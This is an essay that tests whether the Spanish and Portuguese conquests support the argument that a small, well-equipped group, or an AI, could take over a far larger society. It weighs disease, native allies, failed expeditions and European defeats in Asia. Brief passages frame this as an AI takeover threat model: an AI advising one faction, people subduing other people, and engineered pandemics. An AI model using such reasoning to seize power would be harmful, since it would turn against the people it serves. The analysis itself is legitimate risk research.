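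Kokotajlo always said that diplomacy and local allies were crucial, so none of this refutes him. After his talk, he put the native share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent. The reliance on native allies also fits his scenario of an AI that begins as adviser to one human faction, and Shulman's suggestion that people would do much of the work of subduing other people. However, comparing 500 Spaniards with an empire of several million is a misleading measure of how weak a conqueror can be, because the two sides were roughly equal in number at the decisive moment.

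Pizarro's 168 men are a better example of a small group acting alone, at least on the day they captured the Inca emperor. Local forces became important soon afterwards, when some Inca generals joined the march on Cuzco and thousands of Cañari warriors accompanied a Spanish captain in the north. But the evidence for Peru is thinner than for Mexico. According to Dyck, few people who lived through the last days of Inca rule left a record of that time, and most printed accounts came from Spaniards who had not taken part.

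### Barnett and Kokotajlo on disease

Kokotajlo's post mentioned smallpox only once, saying that it swept through Mexico and killed many people on all sides. Matthew Barnett, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, thought Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. Barnett had read Alfred Crosby, Jared Diamond and Charles Mann, and took the consensus among historians to be that Old World diseases were chiefly responsible for the fall of the American empires. Native Americans lacked the immunity that Europeans had built up over centuries of exposure. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed their emperor in about 1526, and so caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases and Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century.

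If Barnett was right, the conquests show very little about what a small advantage in technology or cunning can achieve. He suggested that people worried about AI should think instead about whether it could engineer a pandemic.

One of Kokotajlo's two replies was that Afonso had won without help from disease. Barnett answered that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports, and that the absence of an epidemic might be why the Portuguese didn't take whole empires as the Spaniards did.

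The other reply was that even heavy losses from disease could have left the empires far stronger than the invaders. If disease had killed 90 per cent of the Aztecs and Incas, and their strength had fallen by the same proportion, an empire that had been 10,000 times as strong as the invaders would still have been 1,000 times as strong. A victory against those odds would be almost as surprising and would still need an explanation. Disease also killed the Spaniards' allies, so with fewer deaths both sides would have had more warriors.

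Barnett thought that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people loses much more than 90 per cent of its power, because its chain of command collapses, its fields go untended, and healthy adults leave the fighting to care for the sick. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if nine out of ten Spaniards had died. Another reader summed up his position as a fall in power of 99.9 per cent or more. At 99.9 per cent, the empire that began 10,000 times as strong as its attackers would end up only ten times as strong. A small, well-armed force with local support might beat an empire weakened that much, so its victory might teach us little about whether a small force can defeat a vastly stronger one.

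Kokotajlo then questioned the 90 per cent figure. He recalled that the first epidemics had killed more like half the population, which he thought comparable to the Black Death in fourteenth-century Europe. Most European societies survived it, and he predicted that a historical survey would find few cases of small groups of outsiders taking over large regions during the turmoil. He had not studied the period, but said that if such takeovers were fairly common, he would take this as good evidence that disease was really important.

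The comparison with the Black Death can show that a plague alone is not enough for a small group to take over a society. No group that was immune to the plague and had unfamiliar weapons arrived in Europe at the time, so the comparison cannot show how much a plague helps such a group. The plague also struck Europe's neighbours, who might otherwise have invaded. Barnett's theory requires both an epidemic and an outsider who escapes it, so a lack of takeovers in fourteenth-century Europe would be little evidence against it.

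### The predictions and the books

Kokotajlo posted predictions before he did the reading so that he could not later pretend he had expected whatever he found. The table shows most of these predictions, with the verdicts he added afterwards.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---:|---|
| Deaths from disease among Cortés's allies were within a factor of ten of those among his enemies | 80% | Yes |
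| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease | 80% | Yes |
| There is written evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Somewhere between ambiguous and no |
| Cortés knew much more than Aztec leaders about earlier contacts with Europeans | 90% | Probably, but by less than he expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
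| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses mattered most |
| A smaller Inca population and a civil war would have helped Pizarro just as much without disease | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro based his strategy on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |

This is more than most people do to test a historical analogy, and he reported his misses. But he judged the results himself, and one reader pointed out that the criteria were vague. Nobody can look up Cortés's chance of winning in a world without smallpox, so "yes" in the second row means that Kokotajlo still believed it after reading. His source for the first row had no death tolls, just a statement that the disease had ravaged Tlaxcala as well and the names of a few prominent Tlaxcalans who died.

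That source was Prescott. Dominik Lukeš, who had urged Kokotajlo to look at where the conquerors failed, also told him that a nineteenth-century history was a poor guide and recommended modern books, including *Seven Myths*. Kokotajlo looked at Lukeš's summaries and replied that the modern books seemed more tendentious, because Prescott was at least mainly trying to recount events. Lukeš answered that nobody can recount events without choosing which to include and emphasise.

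Lukeš made the stronger argument. Several of the predictions concerned the Spaniards' cunning and the Aztecs' mistakes, and Prescott's account relied on writers who wanted to show the Spaniards outwitting everyone, although a modern historian with a thesis may well exaggerate too. Kokotajlo later read more widely, including Mann's *1493*, one of the books Barnett had cited against him, and did not change his mind, but his published predictions were scored against Prescott's account.

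### When smallpox arrived, and how many it killed

*Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) is the best check on the dispute for Mexico. It compares a wide range of sixteenth-century Spanish and indigenous sources. Smallpox arrived near Veracruz in April or May 1520, with the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés. It spread slowly inland and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of the city on 30 June.

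These dates weaken both arguments. Barnett was wrong to suggest that disease had wrecked Mexico before Cortés arrived. Cortés had marched inland, allied with Tlaxcala and taken the emperor hostage months before anyone there caught smallpox. The Tlaxcalans also decided to stand by him in the weeks after his defeat, while the disease was still spreading inland. But Kokotajlo's claim that Cortés had ruled Mexico before the epidemic leaves out that the Spaniards lost the capital before smallpox reached it and captured it only after the disease had passed through.

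McCaa thinks the epidemic killed between a tenth and a half of the population, perhaps about 30 per cent, near the middle of that range. The historian Francis Brooks had argued that the epidemic was mild and caused no catastrophe. McCaa was at first somewhat sympathetic to this view, but concluded that Brooks had misread his sources. McCaa also found that the well-known claim that more than half the people died in most provinces came from a garbled copy of a work by the friar Toribio de Motolinía. Motolinía had written that half died in some provinces and a little less in others.

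McCaa does report losses above 90 per cent, but for some lowland regions over the whole sixteenth century. He reports that central Mexico as a whole lost more than half its people in that time, and probably more than three quarters. Several epidemics, forced labour, heavy tribute and ecological damage caused those deaths, most of them after Tenochtitlan fell. The 90 per cent argument therefore started from a figure about three times too high for the war in Mexico. Kokotajlo's later figure of a half was much closer, though still at the top of McCaa's range.

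A death rate of 30 per cent makes Kokotajlo's arithmetic easier, but McCaa's evidence also supports Barnett's view that the damage went well beyond the number of deaths. Almost everyone fell ill at once, so nobody was left to fetch water or prepare food, and many people starved. To show how much nursing matters, McCaa cites a smallpox outbreak among the Hopi of the American Southwest in 1898 and 1899. Of 421 patients who accepted care, 24 (6 per cent) died, while the death rate in a settlement that refused it was 74 per cent.

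Smallpox also killed leaders at a critical time. Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, died in late November or early December 1520, after 80 days in power. New Aztec rulers normally raided subject towns to establish their authority, but his young successor had no chance to do so before Cortés returned and began winning those towns over one by one. Several allied and neighbouring rulers also died, and Cortés wrote that local people asked him to appoint their replacements. Bernal Díaz recalled that the Spaniards re-entered Tetzcoco unopposed partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight.

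The effects of disease and diplomacy are hard to separate in Mexico because the epidemic created many of the openings that Cortés used. Conquerors also had reasons to say little about the epidemic. Cortés gave smallpox about half a page in some 250 pages of letters, and McCaa thinks he mentioned it only because it justified his appointing local rulers without royal permission. A reader who relies on Cortés will tend to underrate both the disease and the allies, and to attribute their effects to his skill.

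Recent historians give Barnett less support than he expected. Dyck describes a group of new books that emphasize alliances over technology and disease. One of them, Alan Covey's history of the fall of the Incas, plays down both technology and disease. But Barnett's case is stronger in Peru than in Mexico, since the epidemic came first and may have caused the civil war. Kokotajlo answered that civil wars are common anyway, so a conqueror does not need a plague to cause one.

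That answer bears on the "chaos & disruption" caveat that Kokotajlo later withdrew. Barnett thought the claim was close to trivial with this caveat, while Kokotajlo thought it still mattered because periods of disruption are common. His reading gave him good reason to deny that smallpox alone had won the war in Mexico, but much less reason to drop the caveat, which covered disruption of any kind. Pizarro arrived during a civil war, and Cortés won with the help of cities that had turned against their own empire. Even Afonso, Kokotajlo's one exception, relied on local conflicts to find allies.

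## How often did Spanish expeditions in the Americas fail?

In his post on the three conquests, Kokotajlo denies that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes", but he did not count the attempts. Spanish expeditions failed often enough for foreigners to remark on it. Hennessy quotes the English adventurer Sir Walter Ralegh, who thought hardly any nation had endured "so many misadventures and miseries" and admired the Spaniards for persisting.

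The Spanish could keep sending expeditions partly because failure cost the Crown so little. Lavender (1992) explains in *De Soto, Coronado, Cabrillo* that the king gave an expedition's leader little more than permission and titles, and took a fifth of any treasure. The leader and his followers paid for the expedition. If they all died, the king could license somebody else.

The table lists a dozen expeditions that failed between 1509 and 1561. Most of the headcounts are historians' usual rounded estimates.

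| Date | Leader | Men | Target | Result | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 1509–10 | Alonso de Ojeda | 300 | Caribbean coast of Colombia | Settlers abandoned the colony | Defeat in war, then hunger |
| 1509–11 | Diego de Nicuesa | 785 | Caribbean coast of Panama | Most of the men died | Shipwreck and hunger |
| 1517 | Francisco Hernández de Córdoba | 110 | Coast of Yucatán | About half the men died, and the leader died of his wounds | Defeat in war |
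| 1521 | Juan Ponce de León | 200 | Colony in Florida | Colonists fled, and the leader died of his wounds | Defeat in war |
| 1524–25 | Francisco Pizarro, first voyage | 80 | Pacific coast south of Panama | Turned back far short of Peru | Hunger and local resistance |
| 1526–28 | Francisco Pizarro, second voyage | 160 | Pacific coast south of Panama | Reached the Inca coast but conquered nothing | Hunger, disease and too few men |
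| 1526 | Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | 600, including colonists | Colony in Georgia or South Carolina | Leader died and about 150 people returned | Disease, hunger and mutiny |
| 1528 | Pánfilo de Narváez | 300 marched inland | Florida and the Gulf coast | Four known survivors | Hunger, disease and storms |
| 1535–37 | Diego de Almagro | 500, plus thousands of Andean auxiliaries | Chile | Returned to Peru | No rich state to seize |
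| 1539–43 | Hernando de Soto | Just over 600 | South-eastern North America | Leader died and 311 people returned | No rich state to seize, and steady losses in war |
| 1540–42 | Francisco Vásquez de Coronado | 300, plus several hundred Indian allies | South-western North America | Returned to Mexico | No rich state to seize |
| 1559–61 | Tristán de Luna | 1,500, including colonists | Colony at Pensacola Bay, Florida | Colonists abandoned the site | Hurricane and hunger |

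Twelve is the top of the range Kokotajlo guessed in his June 2020 talk, and this list is far from complete. Hennessy mentions many expeditions that searched Venezuela and Colombia for the riches of El Dorado and lost men to thirst or poisoned arrows.

Many Spanish expeditions also succeeded. The Spaniards conquered Cuba between 1511 and 1515. Pedro de Alvarado fought his way through Guatemala, Nuño de Guzmán subdued north-western Mexico, and Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada subdued the Chibchas of highland Colombia. Kokotajlo was right that many lesser imitators of Cortés and Pizarro won, but wrong to suggest that few lost.

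### Defeat, hunger and missing empires

War was the main cause of three of the twelve failures. The Real Academia de la Historia's *Alonso de Ojeda* records that the Crown signed contracts with Ojeda and Nicuesa in June 1508. Ojeda landed near what is now Cartagena, where the inhabitants fought with poisoned arrows. According to an early chronicle reproduced by Athena Review, they killed his lieutenant, Juan de la Cosa, and seventy soldiers, and the rest fled to their ships and stayed there until Nicuesa arrived. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Ojeda, Alonso de* (2024) says that Ojeda later left Francisco Pizarro in charge of the young colony while he went to find help, and that the men abandoned it.

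Hernández de Córdoba and Ponce de León also lost to people who had no steel, horses or gunpowder. These defeats bear most directly on the argument from conquest, because Ponce de León had more men in Florida than Pizarro later took to Peru, yet he could not hold a beach. Better weapons were not enough to win, as Kokotajlo would agree. Hernández de Córdoba's defeat is the weakest evidence of the three, because he had come to explore and to trade or capture slaves, and had no plan to conquer Yucatán.

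Hunger, disease or shipwreck caused most of the losses in six other expeditions, and in the remaining three the Spaniards found no state worth seizing. Coronado, for example, marched as far as Kansas looking for golden cities and returned without treasure. These nine expeditions count as failures, but they don't show that the defenders were too strong.

One of Kokotajlo's four lessons is that conquerors could win while knowing very little about the place they were invading. The expeditions that starved also test this lesson, since some of them died mainly because they didn't know where they were.

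### Narváez in Florida

Pánfilo de Narváez was an experienced commander who had helped to conquer Cuba and had led the force that Cortés defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520. In June 1527 he left Spain with about 600 people and a licence to conquer the Gulf coast from Florida to north-eastern Mexico. The fullest account of the expedition is *Adventures in the Unknown Interior of America*, a report that its treasurer, Cabeza de Vaca, published in 1542. More than 140 men deserted during a stop at Santo Domingo, and a hurricane in Cuba then sank two ships and drowned 60 people. About 400 people sailed on to Florida in April 1528 with 80 horses, but only 42 of the horses survived the voyage.

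Narváez had no interpreter. His men found a little gold in a village near Tampa Bay and understood from the inhabitants' signs that a province to the north called Apalachee had plenty more. The pilots believed that Pánuco, the nearest Spanish settlement in Mexico, was 10 or 15 leagues away. It was more than 600 leagues away along the coast, or about 1,800 miles. Cabeza de Vaca argued that they should not leave the ships until they had found a safe harbour. Narváez overruled him and marched inland with 300 men, each carrying two pounds of biscuit and half a pound of bacon, and they never saw the ships again.

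Apalachee's main town turned out to be 40 small thatched houses. The inhabitants set fire to the buildings the Spaniards had occupied, shot at anyone who went for water, and escaped into the swamps. Their arrows could pierce good armour. After 25 days Narváez headed for the sea, where a third of his men fell seriously ill. The Spaniards ate their horses, made nails out of stirrups and spurs, and built five barges. By the time they embarked in September, disease and hunger had killed 40 men and 242 were left. If exactly 300 had set out, arrows, drowning and other causes had killed only 18.

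Most of the others died at sea or on the Texas coast. Narváez, whose barge had the strongest rowers, refused to throw a rope to Cabeza de Vaca's barge and then disappeared. About 80 men came ashore on an island, probably Galveston, where local people fed them and carried them from fire to fire to keep them warm. Only 15 Spaniards survived the winter. Half the islanders died of a bowel disease they had probably caught from the Spaniards. In 1536, after eight years as captives, traders and faith healers, Cabeza de Vaca and three companions reached Spanish Mexico.

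Four survivors out of 300 is about 1.3 per cent. Using 600 as the total would be misleading, because it would mean counting the men who deserted at Santo Domingo and those who stayed with the ships as dead.

Cabeza de Vaca was writing to the king and wanted a command of his own, so his claim that he gave wise advice and was ignored deserves some of the same suspicion as Cortés's letters. But that ambition gave him little reason to exaggerate how completely his expedition had failed.

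Cortés had also landed in a country he barely knew. Lavender describes how Cortés soon found a Spaniard who had learned a Mayan language in captivity, and then a woman known as Marina, who spoke both that language and the Aztecs' own. Through them he could learn who hated whom. Narváez had to rely on gestures and never had the chance to show whether he could use local politics well. Kokotajlo's lesson therefore needs qualifying. Conquerors could start out ignorant if they had a way to learn quickly and enough food to survive while they did.

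### Soto's search for another Peru

Hernando de Soto had almost every advantage that Narváez lacked. He had spent two decades in Central America and Peru, where he led advance parties for Pizarro and saw the gold that the captive emperor Atahualpa paid as ransom. He learned of Narváez's mistakes from Cabeza de Vaca. He brought craftsmen, a herd of pigs and around 240 horses, whereas Cortés had landed with 13 horses. After comparing the conflicting records, the historian Ignacio Avellaneda concludes in *Los Sobrevivientes de la Florida* (National Park Service, 1990) that a little over 600 people sailed from Cuba with Soto. If experience and equipment were enough, Soto should have done at least as well as Cortés.

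Soon after landing in May 1539, Soto found an interpreter, Juan Ortiz, who had come to Florida with Narváez's ships and had lived among the people near Tampa Bay for years. Soto then used Pizarro's method on a small scale. In each new territory, he seized the chief and held him until the chief's people had carried the army's baggage to the next territory. This usually worked, but it gained him very little, because a captive chief could command only his own people and Soto had to seize another chief at each border. He spent part of 1540 in Coosa, a chiefdom that reached from North Carolina into central Alabama. One of Coosa's towns had about 350 inhabitants, and even its capital was tiny compared with Tenochtitlan.

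Soto usually won when his enemies gathered to fight. In October 1540 a chief called Tascaluza lured him into an ambush in the stockaded town of Mabila, in what is now Alabama. The Spaniards fought their way out, surrounded the town and burned it. They lost about 20 men, while a Spanish chronicler put the Indian dead at 2,500. Even if he greatly exaggerated, it was a crushing victory. But the fire destroyed much of the army's spare clothing, weapons and food, and almost 150 Spaniards were wounded.

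The following spring the Chickasaw set fire to the Spanish camp at dawn, killing 12 soldiers and 57 horses. Soto could not replace either. By the winter of 1541–42 he had lost half his force, and only 40 horses remained, most of them lame.

Soto failed partly by choice. At Cofitachequi, in South Carolina, a female ruler welcomed the Spaniards with gifts, and his men wanted to settle there. Soto refused because there was too little food for the army and he still hoped to find another Atahualpa. After Mabila, when he heard that ships were waiting a few days away, he told Ortiz to keep it secret in case the men deserted. If he had settled for a colony, historians might now count his expedition among the modest successes.

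Soto died beside the Mississippi in May 1542. His successor, Luis de Moscoso, tried to walk to Mexico, turned back in Texas because there was too little maize to steal, and built seven boats. The survivors reached Pánuco in September 1543. Avellaneda has identified 257 of them by name and thinks that one participant's total of 311 is probably right. About half of Soto's people therefore survived, compared with one in 75 of those who marched with Narváez. Better preparation and an interpreter seem to have greatly improved survival, but the expedition still ended without a conquest.

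The people who had driven Soto out gained little from his failure. According to Lavender, the fighting weakened their chiefdoms, Old World diseases ravaged them, and the great mound-building societies had vanished by the time English and French colonists arrived in the seventeenth century.

### Wars without a capital to capture

Soto never stayed anywhere long enough to test whether Spain could win a long war against people who had no emperor. Spain failed to win such a war in southern Chile. Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south into the lands of the Mapuche, whom the Spaniards called Araucanians. The Mapuche killed him in 1553. In 1598, at Curalaba, they killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, and over the next few years they drove the Spaniards out of their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain recognised the river as a frontier in the treaty of Quilín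 in 1641. Hennessy dates the final defeat of the Mapuche to the 1880s, long after Chile became independent, and says that repeating rifles and revolvers broke the stalemate.

Loyola's career shows why the two kinds of society were so different to fight. In 1572 he had captured Túpac Amaru, the last independent Inca ruler, whose execution ended the Inca state. The Mapuche had no comparable ruler to capture, because they chose leaders for particular wars and could replace any who died.

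A centralised empire gave an invader several advantages. Its people were used to obeying a ruler, so whoever captured the ruler could issue orders through him, as Pizarro did with Atahualpa. It already collected tribute, which the conquerors could redirect to themselves. Most of its subjects were farmers who could not easily leave their fields, and many resented their rulers enough to join an attack on the capital. Taking the capital could settle the war because so much depended on it.

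None of this worked well against scattered or mobile peoples. Hennessy says that colonists elsewhere in the Americas struggled even to work out who held power in such societies, which made negotiation difficult. Lavender explains that Spanish arms worked well against the massed armies of Mexico and Peru, but that crossbows and muskets were of little use against skilled archers who kept out of sight. Horses helped only where the Spaniards had room to charge and their enemies had no horses. Hennessy notes that Indians on the plains and frontiers acquired horses and fought the Spaniards to a standstill. The Mapuche had generations to learn from their invaders, while the Aztecs and Incas fell too quickly to learn much.

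Some Spanish expeditions may have failed because Spain did not try very hard to conquer people who had little to steal. This probably explains why conquistadors lost interest in much of Central America once they had exhausted its gold, but it does not explain the Chichimeca war. After the Spaniards opened the silver mines of Zacatecas in northern Mexico in the 1540s, nomadic peoples whom they called Chichimecs raided the region for about 40 years. Spain had a strong reason to win because of the silver, and it fought ruthlessly, but Hennessy says that military conquest proved impossible. The Spaniards secured peace by conciliation, which included gifts of food and clothing.

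The Aztecs had also failed to subdue the Chichimecs, and the Incas had failed against the Araucanians. So these peoples survived because they were hard for any empire to conquer, even one with far more warriors nearby than Spain ever had, and not because of a particular Spanish weakness.

Fragmented societies did sometimes fall, though usually slowly. In Central America the Quiché kingdom had broken up into small, hostile groups that the Spaniards had to defeat one at a time. The Spaniards were divided too. Rival bands came up from Panama and down from Mexico, each claiming the right to conquer the same land, and it took 20 years to establish a stable government. Kokotajlo's fourth lesson is that disunity did not stop the conquistadors. That held here in the end, but disunity seems to have delayed them badly. Hennessy contrasts this confusion with Cortés's single expedition under coherent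 leadership.

Yucatán took even more persistence. Francisco de Montejo began his first campaign there in 1527 but abandoned it, and a second attempt failed in the 1530s. His son founded Mérida in 1542, but the Maya launched a major revolt four years later. Hennessy counts 40 years of guerrilla war before the conquest was complete. This supports Dominik Lukeš's claim that political fragmentation made the Maya more resilient, although in northern Yucatán it delayed the conquest by decades rather than preventing it.

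The Itza, another Maya people, fit the pattern less well. They had a king and a capital on a lake island in what is now northern Guatemala. Cortés passed through in 1525 and did not try to take it. The kingdom stayed independent until 1697, when a Spanish force cut a road through the forest, built a warship on the lake and stormed the city. Having a capital made the Itza vulnerable once an army could reach them, but for more than 170 years distance and forest protected them better than decentralisation could have. Centralisation is therefore only part of the explanation, because an empire with good roads and plenty of stored food was also much easier to invade than a kingdom surrounded by jungle.

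### Were there any other empires to conquer?

Kokotajlo's best reply to this list is that the Americas had no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas. Soto's failure supports him, since Soto spent three years looking for another such empire, with ample force to attack one, and did not find it. Kokotajlo could also have used a third case, the Purépecha state in western Mexico. It had held off the Aztecs for decades, but its ruler submitted to one of Cortés's captains in 1522 without a major battle. The Spanish had a very good record of eventually conquering the large, centralised states they reached.

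This makes the argument stronger but narrower. It suggests that a small group can take over a large society if that society has a ruler who can be seized, subjects willing to change sides and an administration that keeps working under new rulers. It gives much less reason to expect a takeover of a society without these features, even one that looks weak. The Aztecs, for example, lost their capital in about two years, although they were far more numerous and better organised than the Mapuche.

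The reply also relies on hindsight. When Soto left Cuba, neither he nor his investors knew that there was no empire in Florida, so his failure still counts towards the odds a conquistador faced when he set out.

Some failures were only temporary. Pizarro had what Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* calls "years of failures and sacrifice" before he met Atahualpa, so he succeeded once in three tries or once in one, depending on whether one counts voyages or campaigns. Almagro gave up on Chile in 1537, and Valdivia founded its capital four years later. Failed expeditions could also help later ones. Remnants of Ojeda's colony founded a settlement at Darién, in what is now Colombia. In 1511 a ship from Darién was wrecked on its way to Santo Domingo. One of the castaways, Gerónimo de Aguilar, learned Mayan, and Cortés picked him up eight years later and used him as an interpreter.

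Defenders who beat one expedition were therefore not safe, because Spain could keep sending more and the next leader might be better informed. This is a serious point in Kokotajlo's favour. But later expeditions often reversed only part of an earlier failure. In Chile, Valdivia's successors held the centre but lost the south. Florida is the usual example of a failure later reversed, because Pedro Menéndez de Avilés founded St Augustine there in 1565, 44 years after Ponce de León's fatal attempt. But Menéndez had a different aim, which was to drive out French Protestants who had settled on the coast, and St Augustine lasted as a small garrison town. Spain never conquered the inland chiefdoms between the Carolinas and the Mississippi, where Soto had looked for another rich empire like Peru.

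## What happened when Europeans met strong states in Africa and Asia?

Europeans easily found rich states in Africa and Asia, whereas Hernando de Soto spent three years searching North America for one to seize. But they conquered very few of the African and Asian states before the middle of the eighteenth century. They mostly held islands and ports, often because a local ruler let them. Even Afonso de Albuquerque, whose conquests were among the greatest successes of this period, suffered serious defeats.

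### Afonso's victories and defeats

At the end of 1513, Afonso held only one of the three ports the king of Portugal had ordered him to take, though Kokotajlo writes that he had completed the plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean by that year. The port he held was Malacca, on the main route from India to China. Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, paid tribute but had no Portuguese garrison, and Afonso had failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in March 1513. He had also captured Goa, on the west coast of India, which was not one of the three.

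The table lists his main attacks on cities. Most of the figures come from *Transactions of the Portuguese in India*, an old English account told from the Portuguese side.

| Date | City | Afonso's force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1507 | Hormuz | 460 men | The ruler agreed to pay tribute, but Afonso left in early 1508 after three of his captains deserted |
| January 1510 | Calicut | 1,600 Portuguese and 600 Indians | Defeat |
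| February 1510 | Goa | 1,700 men, plus local allies | The city surrendered, but the sultan of Bijapur retook it within four months |
| November 1510 | Goa | 1,500 men, plus local allies | Captured and held |
| 1511 | Malacca | 800 Portuguese and 600 Indians | Captured and held |
| 1513 | Aden | 1,700 Portuguese and 800 Indians | Defeat |
| 1515 | Hormuz | 1,500 Portuguese and 700 Indians | The king let him in, and he took control of the port |

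Three of Afonso's seven attacks brought lasting control, and he ended up with three of the five cities he attacked, which is an excellent record for such small forces. Malacca is especially good evidence for Kokotajlo because the defenders clearly had plenty of artillery and still lost, although the claim that the Portuguese found 3,000 cannons there is hard to believe.

At Calicut, Afonso shared command with Fernando Coutinho, the marshal of Portugal. Afonso's men took the shore defences first, and Coutinho, who thought Afonso had cheated him of the honour, marched to storm the ruler's palace. His men captured it and broke ranks to loot it. The defenders came back with reinforcements and killed Coutinho and many others. Afonso tried to rescue them, but a dart hit him in the throat and a stone on the head, and his men carried him unconscious to the shore. A letter from the time in the document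 collection *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* puts the palace only half a league (roughly two miles) from the city, but even at that distance the Portuguese could not rely on their ships to protect them.

At Aden, too many soldiers climbed the scaling ladders at once and the ladders broke. Afonso gave up after four hours. In a letter to the king in the same collection, one of the attackers complained that when the troops fled, "it seemed as if everyone was pursuing them", although the gates were shut and no defenders had come out. With better ladders, Afonso might have taken Aden that day. But when he came back a few months later, the defenders had strengthened the walls, and he sailed away after an exchange of cannon fire.

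His successes also depended on luck and local politics. Kokotajlo's claim that civil war played no part in them is true only in a narrow sense. The king of Hormuz let Afonso land in 1515 because he hoped the Portuguese would rid him of a minister who had seized power at court. Timoja, an Indian privateer with a grudge against his own relatives, suggested the attack on Goa and supplied ships for it. The sultan of Bijapur was young, had just come to the throne, and had another war to fight inland. Afonso also needed help from home to keep Goa. In 1512 about 1,000 men were holding it against 20,000 besiegers when a fleet arrived from Portugal with 1,800 soldiers.

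The failure at Aden mattered because merchants could still send spices to Egypt through the Red Sea. Charles Boxer's *A Note on Portuguese Reactions to the Revival of the Red Sea* (1969) describes how this trade recovered after the Ottomans occupied Aden in 1538. In 1566 the Portuguese viceroy reported that Muslim ships were taking 20,000 to 25,000 quintals of pepper to the Red Sea each year (a quintal was about a hundredweight), while Portuguese ships took only 10,000 to 12,000 to Lisbon. The viceroy may have exaggerated to get more ships, but if he was even roughly right, the Portuguese had lost the monopoly that Afonso's ports were supposed to give them, even though they still held most of those ports.

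### Defeats from Morocco to Taiwan

Kokotajlo answered the charge of cherry-picking partly by arguing that the Portuguese had no other Indian Ocean where they could have failed. But they fought strong states elsewhere and lost. The worst defeat was in Morocco, where King Sebastian landed in 1578 with well over 15,000 men. The Moroccans killed him at the battle of Alcácer Quibir and killed or captured almost his entire army. He left no heir, and two years later the king of Spain took the Portuguese throne.

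The Portuguese began badly in China. They had seized Malacca, whose sultan paid tribute to the Ming emperor, and one of their captains built a fort near Canton without permission. In 1521 a Ming fleet attacked the Portuguese ships there and drove them away. Another Portuguese squadron arrived the next year, hoping to make peace, and lost two ships in a second battle. The historian Tonio Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that Portuguese guns gave the Chinese a lot of trouble at first, and that Ming officials quickly began copying them. The Portuguese got permission to settle at Macau in the 1550s. They paid rent, and Chinese officials could close the gate on the only road into the town and cut off its food.

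Some Spaniards thought that China would fall as Mexico had. In 1576 Francisco de Sande, the governor of the Philippines, told Philip II that 4,000 to 6,000 men could conquer it. Philip told him to stay on good terms with the Chinese. Ten years later, leading colonists in Manila proposed an army of more than 20,000, about half of it from Europe and the rest from Japan and the Philippines. Philip never sent it, and after the defeat of the Armada in 1588 he had more urgent uses for his ships. Because the invasion was never attempted, it would not appear in a list of failed invasions.

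The Dutch fought a Chinese army on Taiwan, where their East India Company had ruled a colony since 1624. In April 1661 the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong, whom Europeans called Koxinga, landed with about 25,000 men. He was losing a war against the Manchus on the mainland and needed a new base. The Dutch had roughly a thousand soldiers. About 240 Dutch musketeers marched out, expecting a few volleys to scatter the enemy, but Koxinga's men kept their formation and killed about half of the musketeers. After a nine-month siege, the Dutch surrendered their main fort, Zeelandia, in February 1662.

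The English East India Company had no more success against the Mughal empire, which ruled most of India. In 1686 Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the company in London, sent ten ships and several hundred soldiers to force better terms of trade from the Mughals. In Bengal the soldiers retreated to a swampy island, where many died of fever. On the west coast, a commander in Mughal service landed at Bombay and besieged the company's fort for more than a year. In 1690 the company's envoys prostrated themselves before the emperor Aurangzeb, asked his pardon and agreed to pay a fine of 150,000 rupees. He let the company resume trading, and that August one of its agents settled at the site that became Calcutta.

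### Did Europeans have a military advantage?

The political scientist Jason Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, uses this pattern to attack a popular explanation for the rise of the West. As Sarah Kinkel (2019) summarises it in a review of Sharman's later book, *Empires of the Weak*, the military revolution thesis holds that guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to build larger, better-trained armies between 1450 and 1750. According to the thesis, these armies needed bureaucracies to manage them, and the resulting states could defeat everyone else. Sharman objects that the expeditions Europeans sent overseas had none of this. Afonso commanded a couple of thousand men, and many of them were more interested in looting than in drilling.

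Sharman argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and deferring to powerful rulers. In *Empires of the Weak* he calls their expansion "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". The company's apology to Aurangzeb and the rent for Macau are good examples of this deference. He attributes much of the Europeans' success in the Americas to disease. According to a review in the New York Journal of Books, he thinks they won at sea largely by default, because the rulers of the great Asian and African states cared mainly about land.

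This last claim is the weakest part of the argument. Egypt sent a fleet to India to fight the Portuguese, who destroyed it at Diu in 1509, and the Ottomans sent another in 1538. In the discussion of his predictions about Cortés, Kokotajlo likewise said he found it hard to believe that the Ottomans would not have taken over the Indian Ocean if they could. Deference also cannot explain Goa or Malacca, which the Portuguese took by force.

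Geoffrey Parker, in *The Military Revolution* (1988), offers a better explanation for these ports. He emphasises two inventions: ships that could fire heavy guns from their sides, and low, thick-walled forts with angled bastions, which gave defenders a clear shot at anyone who approached the walls. A small garrison in such a fort could hold out until ships brought help. In 1570 the sultan of Bijapur besieged Goa with an army that reportedly numbered 100,000. The Portuguese had about 650 soldiers and 3,000 militia at the start, and they held the city for eleven months until the sultan withdrew. But during the same war, the ruler of Calicut starved out the garrison of the Portuguese fort at Chaliyam, a few miles from his city.

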